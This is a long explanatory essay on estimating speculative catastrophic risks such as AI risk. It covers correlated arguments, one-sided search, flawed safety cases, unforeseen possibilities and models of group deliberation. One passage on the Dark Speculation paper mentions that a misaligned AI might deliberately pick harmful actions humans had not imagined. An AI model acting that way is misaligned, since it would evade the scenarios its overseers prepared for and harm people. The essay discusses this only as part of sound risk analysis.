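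Nobody has measured how correlated the arguments about a speculative risk are, so a reader has to look for what they have in common. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants whose recommendations agree because they used the same dataset. Arguments can also share a premise or an analogy. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere recalls that many of the early arguments he absorbed seemed to come from imagining either AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, or a far more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that looked for its own problem-solving rules. The concerns were alien values, a desire for world domination, skilled deception and self-improvement. Sempere is unsure how many of them apply to systems built by deep learning. All four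 may depend on the same picture of AI, so a reader who counts them as independent arguments may overestimate the evidence.

The same can happen on the sceptical side. Sempere suggests that people might adapt to advanced AI as they adapted to electricity, the internet and social media. All three examples support a single analogy.

When arguments share a doubtful premise, adding more of them can raise an estimate only so far. Suppose five arguments each have a likelihood ratio of 3 if their shared premise is true and no weight if it is false. A reader starts at 2% and gives the premise a 50% chance, and the arguments don't bear on whether it is true. The reader's estimate should be 83% if the premise is true and 2% if it is false, which averages to about 43%. Another 95 arguments from the same premise could raise this only to 51%. A single consideration that lowered the premise's chance to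 10% would reduce the 43% estimate to about 10%, so the reader would do better to study the premise than to collect more arguments that depend on it.

People's estimates can also depend on one another. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a prominent thinker who writes a report on a new danger, such as mirror bacteria, and puts the risk at 5%. A few other thinkers read the report and give figures close to 5%, and then everyone else adopts that figure because so many clever people agree. If the first person had written 0.1%, that might have become the consensus. Someone who polled the whole community would collect many answers but little evidence beyond the original report.

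Ignoring a correlation can also make an estimate too low. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. As titotal notes, the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives several of them is probably stronger than he first seemed. People who multiply the probabilities of several steps towards a catastrophe can make the same mistake if they estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

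### Searching mostly on one side

Suppose twenty independent considerations bear on the probability of a catastrophe. Ten have a likelihood ratio of 2 and ten have a ratio of 1/2, so they cancel, and a full survey would leave a 2% prior at 2%. Someone finds eight of the considerations that raise the probability and three of those that lower it. The combined ratio is 2⁵, or 32, and their estimate rises to 40%, although every argument they found is sound and they weighed each one correctly.

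They could correct the estimate if they knew what share of the arguments on each side they had found. If they thought they had found 80% of the arguments on each side, they should expect about two more for the catastrophe and about one more against it, and their estimate should rise to about 61%. If they thought they had found 80% of the arguments for the catastrophe but only 30% of those against it, the estimate should return to 2%. They can't tell from the eleven arguments which assumption is right.

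Sempere thinks the arguments about AI risk come from a search of this kind. In his view, a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments for the danger, and no community has spent as much time looking for arguments against it. He quotes a member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compares AI risk to Christian theology. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so a fair-minded person who reads the literature will often find that the defenders have better answers.

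The forecaster also thought the imbalance could last, because someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance below one in a million will probably work on something else. The people who stay and write about it are mostly those who found it plausible. Neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy specialists who leave early may have only weak objections, which the worried community can answer easily. The forecaster thought their case might have been much more competitive if they had spent years on it.

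Sempere also describes worried people who say they can convince any individual sceptic, but only by dealing with that person's particular objections. This could be because the objections are bad, or because the worried people meet them one at a time. Suppose an advocate has two arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, and ten newcomers each have a different objection with a ratio of 1/3. The two arguments outweigh any single objection, so all ten newcomers leave more worried. Yet the two arguments and ten objections together have a ratio of about 1 to 6,600. If the advocate can refute the objections completely, they have no weight and the newcomers are right to change their minds, but if the advocate merely outweighs each one, all the arguments and objections need to be weighed together.

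Selection may affect the sceptics' arguments as well. Someone who rejects the case for a risk within an hour knows only the objections that people think of that quickly. titotal mentions that people may avoid information that would make them feel doomed, or may assume that the future will resemble the present. Both habits would reduce the number of people looking for arguments that a catastrophe is likely. In the Samotsvety discussion, the forecaster accepted that dissenting from the worried consensus might bring some rewards, but doubted that they outweighed the tendency for worried people to join the field.

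Sempere acknowledges that selection doesn't show the worried view is wrong. The forecaster pointed out that defenders of evolution had also compiled large collections of answers to creationists, and evolution is true. Selection weakens the inference from "our side has the better arguments" to "our side is right", so it should move readers back towards their priors. A better test would be whether people tend to become more worried as they learn more, provided they didn't choose to study the subject because they already found it worrying. Sempere himself put the probability of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, and he thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably mistaken.

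People can also select too strongly among arguments on the same side. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) examines how easily produced AI-generated results can mislead scientists, and its calculation applies equally well to arguments. Suppose one attempt to argue for a claim produces something convincing 90% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false. A convincing argument from a single attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 45. But if people make twenty independent attempts and publish only the best one, they will have something convincing to publish for nearly every true claim and for 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰) of false ones. The ratio falls to about 3, and readers who see only the published argument can't tell how many attempts were made.

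Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend that scientists measure how often a procedure gives convincing results when the effect is absent. A similar test for speculative risks would ask capable people to write the strongest case they can that technologies known to be harmless are dangerous, and then count how often readers are convinced. This would supply one of the missing figures in an argument's likelihood ratio, although advocates who believe what they write may argue better than volunteers who don't.

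Another remedy is to divide the work between two teams. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recommend a blue team of experts that tries to assess a risk objectively and a red team that tries to show the danger is real, with several rounds of criticism between them. If Sempere is right about AI, research on AI risk most needs a well-funded team that tries to show the danger is small.

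### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with very low estimates. When an expert calculates the risk of a catastrophe, the result is the probability that it happens if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we think that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The formula gives

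10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report contains a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get the dose of a drug wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them.

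The paper divides possible flaws into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8. A failure of calculation led to the loss of a spacecraft on its way to Mars in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was designed for metric ones.

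Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, on the grounds that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than the stated risk.

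The collider's safety case had a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, but nobody could have known this when the collider started.

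Independent arguments can reduce the danger of a flaw. The safety analysis for CERN's Large Hadron Collider rested on three arguments about microscopic black holes. First, any that formed would evaporate almost immediately. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail. Ord and colleagues still thought the analysis should not settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and its safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument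 for such a low figure.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, doubt about the argument will almost always raise the estimate, because almost any figure for what happens if it fails will be higher. They note that doubt lowers extremely high estimates in the same way. If an argument implies a 90% risk, and there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound and the risk is really 2%, the estimate should fall to about 72%. For AI risk, Sempere similarly recommends separating what a model implies from the chance that the model is roughly right.

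The formula's weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Someone who abandons an argument returns to the credence they would have held without it, so disagreements about priors return too. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in five million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound. Someone who would put the risk at 1% without the argument should estimate about one in 100,000, while someone who would put it at one in a million should stay close to one in five million.

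### Considerations nobody has thought of

Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn the conclusion we would otherwise reach about what to do. In a 2014 talk, he imagined a hiker in a forest who adjusts her direction and decides how much water she can safely pour out, then notices that her compass needle has come loose, which means her careful adjustments may have been taking her the wrong way.

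With asteroid defence, someone who accepts each such consideration in turn will first support the technology, then oppose it, then support it again. Technology for deflecting asteroids seems to make humanity safer, but somebody could also use it to steer an asteroid into the Earth. titotal quotes a post arguing that, on certain assumptions, the technology makes us safer only if the chance of such misuse this century is below about 1 in 10,000, and that it would be overconfident to believe the chance is that low. titotal replies that very few people want to kill billions, that a mission would need the cooperation of dozens or hundreds of people, and that hitting the Earth is much harder than missing it.

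The martingale rule applies to crucial considerations too. Suppose Anna, at 3.3%, learns that one more consideration exists, with a likelihood ratio of either 50 or 1/50. She should think there is about a 5% chance that it will raise her estimate to 63%, and a 95% chance that it will lower it to 0.07%. She has no reason to change her estimate now, but it is much less resilient than before.

Anna knew what she might learn, but real discoveries often introduce possibilities that a person had never considered and so had given no credence. Bayes' rule can't assign credences to these possibilities because it only revises existing credences. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that a person who becomes aware of new possibilities should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, a rule they called reverse Bayesianism.

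Suppose someone gives 6% to catastrophe by one route, 2% to catastrophe by another, and 92% to safety. They then discover a third route and give it 8%. The rule requires them to multiply the old figures by 0.92, which gives 5.5%, 1.8% and 84.6%, and their total for catastrophe rises from 8% to 15.4%. The rule does not determine how much probability the new route should get, and that choice accounts for almost the whole change.

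The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how we should compare the old ones. In one example, you see your partner, who had claimed to be working that evening, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests a possibility you hadn't considered, that they are planning you a surprise party. An innocent friendship now looks more probable relative to an affair, because it can explain what you saw. Similarly, a monitoring station's readings may seem to show a dangerous leak until an engineer mentions a kind of sensor fault that nobody had considered.

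Anna Mahtani's objection concerns how we describe the old possibilities. Suppose you think British coins always have a lion on the tails side, and you then learn that some have Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails should each stay at 50%, but the probability of seeing a lion must fall, so you can't keep both the ratio of heads to tails and the ratio of heads to lions.

The difficulty affects risk estimates. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 8%, assuming that any catastrophe would be an accident, and then becomes aware of deliberate misuse. If they keep the ratio of catastrophe to safety fixed, the total stays at 8%, and whatever they assign to misuse comes out of the share for accidents. If they instead keep the ratio of accidents to safety fixed and give misuse 2%, the total rises to 9.8%. Before applying the rule, they have to decide whether their 8% covered everything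 that could go wrong or only what they had thought of.

One way to deal with an incomplete survey is to set aside some probability for whatever it has missed. The total is then less likely to jump when someone thinks of a new consideration, but it is hard to know how much probability to set aside. It is also hard to update that amount, because nobody can say how probable the current evidence would be under a hypothesis that nobody has described.

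In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this problem undermines attempts to choose the action with the best overall consequences for everyone. We are unaware of many consequences of our actions, and have only a vague idea of others. He denies that we can simply assume the unknown effects cancel out, and thinks our estimates should be imprecise enough that we often can't say which of two actions is better. His argument mainly concerns the value of actions, which depends on effects far into the future. Someone could accept this argument and still give a fairly narrow range for the probability of one catastrophe in the next ten years.

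### Telling whether a survey is nearly full

Social scientists often decide when to stop interviewing people about a topic by looking for "saturation", the point at which new interviews no longer produce new themes. In a 2006 study, Greg Guest and colleagues analysed sixty interviews from two West African countries and found that they had reached saturation within the first twelve. Someone studying a risk could similarly interview experts until no one offers a new argument. But if all the experts belong to one community and have read the same books, the interviews will reach saturation quickly even if there are many other arguments elsewhere.

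Good published a more precise method in 1953, which he credited to Turing. If a naturalist has caught many animals, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of animals caught. Likewise, if experts mention arguments 100 times in all, and six of the arguments come up only once, the chance that the next mention will be of a new argument is about 6%.

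The capture-recapture method estimates how many remain in total. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many faults their inspections missed. Suppose one team finds 20 considerations about a risk and another finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team has rediscovered 12/20 of the first team's considerations. If it finds the same share of all considerations, the total is

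20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two teams have found 23 different considerations between them, so about two would remain.

This calculation assumes that the teams search independently, that every consideration is equally easy to find, that no new ones appear in the meantime, and that there is a rule for deciding when two arguments are the same. None of these assumptions is likely to hold for a speculative risk. If thirty more considerations depend on knowledge that neither team has, the estimate will still be 25. Teams that have read the same papers will find the same arguments, which makes the survey look more complete than it is.

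Using teams from different fields that work without contact would make the estimate more informative, though readers should still treat it as a minimum. Another test would be to give capable people the literature from before someone discovered an important flaw and see how many find it. The flaw Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in the collider analysis would be a good example.

Even an accurate count of the missing considerations wouldn't show how far an estimate could still move. Two with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would hardly matter, while a single one with a ratio of 100 could change the decision. A survey can therefore list nearly every consideration and still give an unreliable estimate. People can sometimes show that a survey is incomplete by finding a new consideration, but no available method shows that a survey of a speculative risk is nearly complete.

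### Pricing catastrophes that have never happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to search for catastrophes missing from risk estimates and to estimate their size. It divides possible catastrophes from advanced AI into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency adds these estimates to those for observed events, publishes the result and starts another round.

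The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium on a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

In the model, catastrophes arrive at random, and the expected yearly loss from each type is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk, and so underestimates it by

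(1 − π) × frequency × average damage

Suppose the imagined scenarios together imply one catastrophe per century with average damage of $50 billion, or expected damage of $500 million a year. An analyst who notices only the scenarios that account for 40% of that damage will underestimate it by $300 million a year.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is meant to prevent the process from exaggerating risks. A writer can describe the end of the world, but the underwriters can give the story a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also find that speculation helps most at the beginning if ordinary analysts gradually become better at noticing imagined risks. It should continue as long as another round is worth the resources it takes. When to stop depends on expectations about the next unimagined catastrophe, and if new kinds keep appearing, it may be best never to stop.

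The model measures the ordinary analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate, which its main version assumes is right on average, so it doesn't show that speculation brings estimates closer to the truth. The paper considers over-anxious underwriters separately and finds that they can make a technology look unacceptably dangerous. It also acknowledges that writers may keep producing scenarios that resemble familiar ones, and that a misaligned AI might choose exactly the harmful actions that humans had not imagined.

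The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined, so adding a new type of catastrophe can only raise it. A coherent estimate of the total risk wouldn't rise so predictably. Suppose an analyst gives 5% to the scenarios on the list and 3% to those still missing. When the analyst adds a new scenario with a probability of 1%, the total should stay at 8% if the scenario is the kind the analyst expected to have missed. Without an allowance for missing scenarios, people may think the world has become more dangerous when the list has only become longer.

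### Reporting ignorance separately

Someone with an incomplete survey could report the evidence they have separately from the extent of their ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes doing this with two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

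Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

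An expert on AI risk would give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn converts these to a probability with the formula C/(C + N). In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have the same Belief:

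| Group | Evidence for (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

If these were the groups' real views, they would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is for safety. Nobody asked them for the three numbers, so the table only illustrates what a single probability can leave out. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

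Lohn acknowledges that the method's rules for combining experts' judgements can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that people have had more practice judging probabilities than Belief and Plausibility. Lohn's main aim is to help people think and communicate about risk, which doesn't require Belief and Plausibility to be more accurate than probabilities.

The conversion to a probability also assumes a prior without stating it. In the brief's example, two independent experts put the risk at 15% and 20% and assign no weight to ignorance. Dempster's rule, a standard method, combines these into 4.2%, lower than either estimate, because it treats any figure below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. But if both experts started from a prior of 2%, their estimates imply that they found evidence for catastrophe, with likelihood ratios of 8.6 and 12.25. If that evidence is independent,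 the combined estimate should be 68%.

If the two experts had read the same articles, neither calculation would be right. In that case, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which here means averaging their log-odds and gives about 17%. The same two answers can therefore lead to an estimate of 4%, 17% or 68%, depending on the experts' starting probabilities and how much of their evidence they shared.

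## Groups that exchange arguments, in simulations and in experiments

Experts learn many of the arguments about a speculative risk from one another. If the members of a group shared every consideration they knew, they could disagree only because their priors differed or because they gave the arguments different weights. But people leave things out, forget, and distrust what they hear. Philosophers and sociologists study the effects by simulating agents, each with one rule for choosing what to argue and another for responding. Psychologists have run experiments that put people in similar situations.

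Researchers who run simulations and those who run experiments both use "polarization" for two different outcomes. A group may split into opposed camps, or people who already lean the same way may all become more extreme, which is a form of agreement.

### Arguments as logical constraints

In *Debate Dynamics*, the philosopher Betz (2013) used simulations to study whether arguing overcomes disagreement and brings opponents closer to the truth. Each agent accepts or rejects every sentence under discussion, instead of having credences. An argument requires anyone who accepts its premises to accept its conclusion. If a new argument makes an agent's position incoherent, the agent restores coherence by changing its verdict on as few sentences as possible.

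Suppose Anna and Ben both believe that a technology will be powerful, that people will not control it, and that there will be no catastrophe. Someone then argues that a powerful technology nobody controls will cause a catastrophe. Both accept the argument, but Anna gives up the claim that the technology will be powerful, while Ben accepts that there will be a catastrophe. They used to agree on all three claims and now agree only that people will not control the technology.

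Early arguments can therefore reduce agreement. Later ones tend to restore it because they leave fewer coherent positions to hold. Betz's measure of how far a debate has progressed is its inferential density:

density = 1 − log₂(number of coherent positions) / (number of sentences)

With twenty sentences, there are about a million possible positions at a density of 0. At 0.5 there are 1,024, at 0.8 there are 16, and at 1 there is only one, which everybody must hold. If every argument is valid, that position is the truth, since a valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. But a single fallacious argument can exclude the truth, and the group will then agree on a false position.

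In the simulations with randomly constructed arguments, agents were slow to agree. Among pairs who agreed on more than 80% of the sentences at a density of 0.4, average agreement fell until the density reached about 0.6. In some debates, the coherent positions had by then split into separate clusters. Two agents in the same cluster agreed more as it shrank, passing 95% agreement by a density of 0.8. Where the positions stayed connected, pairs didn't reach similar agreement until a density of about 0.9.

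Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, used a model of the same kind to study polarization. The agents didn't imitate or avoid anyone, and each was equally likely to argue with any other, but their opinions still polarized as arguments accumulated. When agents argued from premises they held themselves, low polarization was less likely, and a group that began in two opposed camps stayed that way. Even opposed camps moved partway back together when agents argued from premises their listener held.

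An advocate who wants to persuade a sceptic about a speculative risk would therefore do better to start from what the sceptic already believes. But debaters may have little reason to make the effort. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) modelled debaters who want to find the truth but dislike changing their minds. Each would rather let others explore unfamiliar views, so the best strategies for individuals leave the group worse off.

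A divided panel also can't always settle the matter by voting. In this example, each expert's views are consistent with the argument that a powerful, uncontrolled technology will cause a catastrophe:

| | Powerful? | Controlled? | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hana | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

The majority's answers contradict the argument that all three experts accept. In the simulations in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (Kopecky 2025), such contradictions were strongly associated with a wide variety of opinions in the group, but not with polarization. A panel with many different views may therefore have more trouble producing a coherent report than one split into two camps.

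### Who hears which arguments

The sociologists Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache published a simpler model in 2013. Each argument supports or opposes a single claim, and an agent's opinion is the balance of the arguments it remembers. Agents remember only a limited number, so each new argument replaces an old one. They are more likely to talk to agents whose opinions resemble their own, a tendency sociologists call homophily.

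An agent that leans slightly towards the claim mostly meets others that lean the same way, so it mostly hears arguments in favour. Its opinion becomes more extreme, which makes it even less likely to meet an opponent. The group can split in two even though no agent tries to disagree with another. In a closed group, an argument that every member has forgotten can't return, so each camp may lose the other side's arguments entirely.

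Sven Banisch and Eckehard Olbrich extended the model to several issues in 2021, so that one argument can count for one claim and against another. For example, evidence that governments can't control a technology supports the claim that it is dangerous and counts against the claim that a moratorium would work. People who exchange such arguments may come to hold linked opinions on both questions. Kopecky points out, however, that both models produce opposed camps only when the agents prefer partners similar to themselves.

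Agreement can also come from limited exposure. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) simulated groups choosing among options and found that members with limited information could reach a consensus where full information would have left them fundamentally divided. Some groups were made up of "advocates", who argued for whatever they thought benefited them most, and others of "diplomats", who argued for their second choice if their first would be the worst for the listener. Whether a group agreed depended both on how its members argued and on their initial preferences.

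### Trust

Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, describes Laputa, a program whose agents update by Bayes' rule. An agent treats another's argument as a signal whose strength depends on how reliable it thinks the speaker is. If it expects the speaker to be right with probability t, an argument for the claim has a likelihood ratio of

t / (1 − t)

A trust of 75% gives a ratio of 3. Agents also raise their trust in a speaker who argues for what they already believe, and lower it when the argument surprises them.

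Olsson simulated 1,000 groups for ten rounds in a "closed room", where agents made no outside inquiries. The agents trusted one another and began with credences just above 50%. They argued for a view only if their credence in it passed a threshold, which averaged 75%. Nearly all the agents ended up close to certain. The few who were confident enough to speak at first persuaded others, who then began arguing for the same view. Three arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, are enough to raise a 55% credence to 97%.

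This certainty comes from two assumptions. The first is that agents always have a new argument for whatever they believe, whereas the considerations on a real question may run out. The second is that agents treat each speaker as an independent source, even after the speakers have influenced one another. Olsson accepts that the second assumption disconnects agents from reality after a few rounds, but considers it psychologically realistic because people tend to assume sources are independent unless they have a reason not to.

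Sincere agents who distrusted one another typically split. In one run, two sincere agents both leaned towards the claim, but each expected the other to be right only 38% of the time, so an argument for the claim had a likelihood ratio of 0.61 and would lower a 60% credence to 48%. After some fluctuation, one agent became certain that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Each kept hearing surprising arguments from a source it distrusted, so its trust fell further. Discussion may therefore increase disagreement among experts who suspect each other's motives, even if they are all honest and agreed at first.

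### Forgetting and scrutiny

In *Rational social and political polarization* (2019), Daniel Singer and colleagues compared ways for agents to choose which argument to forget when their memory is full. Agents that forgot at random, or forgot the weakest argument, came to agree. Agents that forgot the weakest argument against the view they currently favoured split into camps.

Suppose a person starts at 50% and can remember only three arguments at a time. The three they remember have likelihood ratios of 3, 1.5 and 1/2, which combine to 2.25 and put the person at 69%. They then hear another argument with a ratio of 1/2. All four arguments together justify 53%. If the person forgets the weakest argument (ratio 1.5), the remaining three give 43%. If they forget one of the two arguments against their view, they stay at 69%, as if they had never heard the new argument.

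Singer and colleagues think the second policy can be rational for someone with limited memory, because the balance of all the reasons gives some indication of which ones are misleading. The split arises because agents work out their opinion afresh from whatever reasons they still remember. A person who remembered only the figure of 53%, and updated from there, would avoid the problem without remembering any arguments. Writing down an estimate each time one learns something new could therefore help.

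The philosopher Kevin Dorst has a model in which people who examine arguments rationally can still expect to move in a particular direction. The code accompanying the paper, Dorst (2021), in *Rational polarization and ambiguous evidence*, includes the case of a person who is 50% sure of a claim and about to hear an argument for it. The argument is equally likely to be good or bad. The person's credence in the claim should be 80% if they know the argument is good and 20% if they know it is bad. But good arguments are easier to recognize. If the argument is good, the person will be 90% sure of that, and if it is bad, they will be only 60% sure that it is bad. Their new credence will therefore be one of two figures:

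- after a good argument, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
- after a bad argument, 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%

The average is 59%, so the person can expect the argument to raise their credence by nine points. The martingale rule fails because the person can't tell exactly how much support the evidence gives. Hearing the argument still makes them more accurate on average, reducing their expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.19. Someone who hears a similar argument against the claim can expect their credence to fall to 41%, so the two people's credences will predictably diverge even though both people become more accurate on average.

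A similar asymmetry appears when people look for flaws in arguments. In another example, there is a 50% chance that an argument has a flaw and a 25% chance that a person will find one. If they find a flaw, they become certain that it exists. If they miss one that is there, they are still two-thirds sure that the argument has a flaw, because something seems wrong. If there is no flaw, their credence in one falls to one third. On average, searching raises their credence from 50% to 58%. A person who mostly searches for flaws in arguments against their own view will therefore tend to become more confident in that view.

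Dorst simulated two groups of twenty agents that all began with 50% credence in a claim and made 300 searches each. At every step, an agent chose between two studies, one for the claim and one against, and examined the one it expected to learn more from. One group was better at finding flaws in favourable studies and the other in unfavourable ones. The groups' credences diverged, and a larger difference in skill generally increased the gap.

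The main objection to these models is that people may be able to infer how good an argument is from their own reaction to it. Someone who notices that they are at 44% after hearing the argument could infer that it was bad and fall to 20%. If people could always do this, they would end at 80% or 20%, with an average of 50%, and the predictable drift would disappear. Dorst's result requires people to remain unsure which response to their evidence is rational. This seems plausible for arguments about speculative risks, which are hard to assess.

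### When good evidence is easier to find near the truth

People who are wrong may find it harder to get good evidence, because their beliefs affect where they look. Yu (2026), in *Deliberation, Learning Conditional Probability, and Risk*, models this by placing agents on a line with two possible answers, one of them true. Evidence spreads out from the truth, but an agent can take in only evidence within a certain range of its own position. When a piece of evidence falls outside that range, the agent picks up a random item from within the range instead. In one setting, an agent 25 units from the truth learns almost nothing, because its next piece of evidence has about a 49% chance of being misleading, while agents nearer the truth do better.

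Agents average what they have learned over their last fifty rounds. If an agent stays very close to one of the answers for five rounds, it announces that answer as its conclusion and stops investigating. Yu compared sixteen ways of communicating, which differed in how widely agents shared evidence and conclusions, under 2,500 combinations of conditions. Yu simulated each one 1,200 times per combination and counted a run as a success if a majority of the group found the truth within 1,500 rounds.

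Sharing both evidence and conclusions as widely as possible was often not the best policy. If good evidence was hard to find, groups did best when agents shared their conclusions but not their evidence. The success rate of these groups was sometimes more than 30 percentage points higher than that of groups that shared all their evidence but no conclusions. Sharing poor evidence pulled everyone towards a compromise, including agents who had happened to start near the truth and could otherwise have found it quickly. If good evidence was available but noisy, sharing it helped because the errors averaged out.

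One sample run shows the danger of announcing conclusions. Two of nine agents found the truth first, but five others announced the false answer and began to draw the last two towards it. The last two reached the truth only because agents in the model ignore conclusions more than 100 rounds old.

A group studying a speculative risk can't easily tell which conditions it is in. In Yu's model, when an agent settles on a view, that is some evidence that the view is correct, because agents that get close to the truth receive better evidence and stay there. But it isn't clear that people who are nearly right about a speculative risk find better arguments than people who are badly wrong.

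### What people do in discussion

Experiments on group discussion began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis, which reported that groups made riskier decisions than their members had made privately. Later researchers found that groups sometimes became more cautious instead. In general, they found that discussion strengthens whichever tendency most members already have. Olsson cites a 1975 experiment by David Myers, in which moderately profeminist women became more strongly profeminist after talking together.

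The psychologists Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein attributed such shifts to the arguments people hear. Suppose five people each start at 50% and know the same argument against a claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5. Each also knows two of four independent arguments for the claim, which have likelihood ratios of 1.5 each. Everyone is at 60% before the discussion. Once they pool all four favourable arguments, everyone should be at 77%. If all five had known the same two favourable arguments, they should have stayed at 60%.

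The evidence broadly supports this account. Martin Kaplan found in 1977 that arguments people already knew didn't shift their positions, and Vinokur and Burnstein reported similar results in 1978. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found an average correlation of about 0.75 between shifts in opinion and the arguments people encountered. The rival explanation is that people shift because they compare themselves with others and want to be at least as far in the favoured direction. The corresponding correlation was about 0.44, so both processes seem to operate.

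Vinokur and Burnstein also put two opposed groups of three people into one discussion. The two sides moved closer together, most on obscure factual questions such as the past population of the United States. They moved least on familiar public controversies such as capital punishment, probably because each side had already heard the other's arguments. Speculative risks may start out more like the factual questions and become more like the controversies as people learn the arguments.

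The persuasive-arguments account assumes that people tell each other what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in 1985 with groups of four students choosing among three imaginary candidates for student president. The full set of information favored one candidate. When every member had read all of it, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the best candidate's good points among the members so that each saw only a few. Those groups still had all the information between them, but only about 18% chose the best candidate.

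Simple probability explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose members held different pieces of the information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had all of it. A panel on a speculative risk may therefore agree mainly because of what most of its members already knew, and never hear a decisive fact known to only one specialist.

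### The order and strength of arguments

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1992 that people who revise an opinion after each piece of evidence average it with what they already think, instead of multiplying odds. In a simple version of their model, an argument of strength s changes a credence as follows:

- an argument for the claim: new credence = old credence + s × (1 − old credence)
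- an argument against it: new credence = old credence − s × old credence

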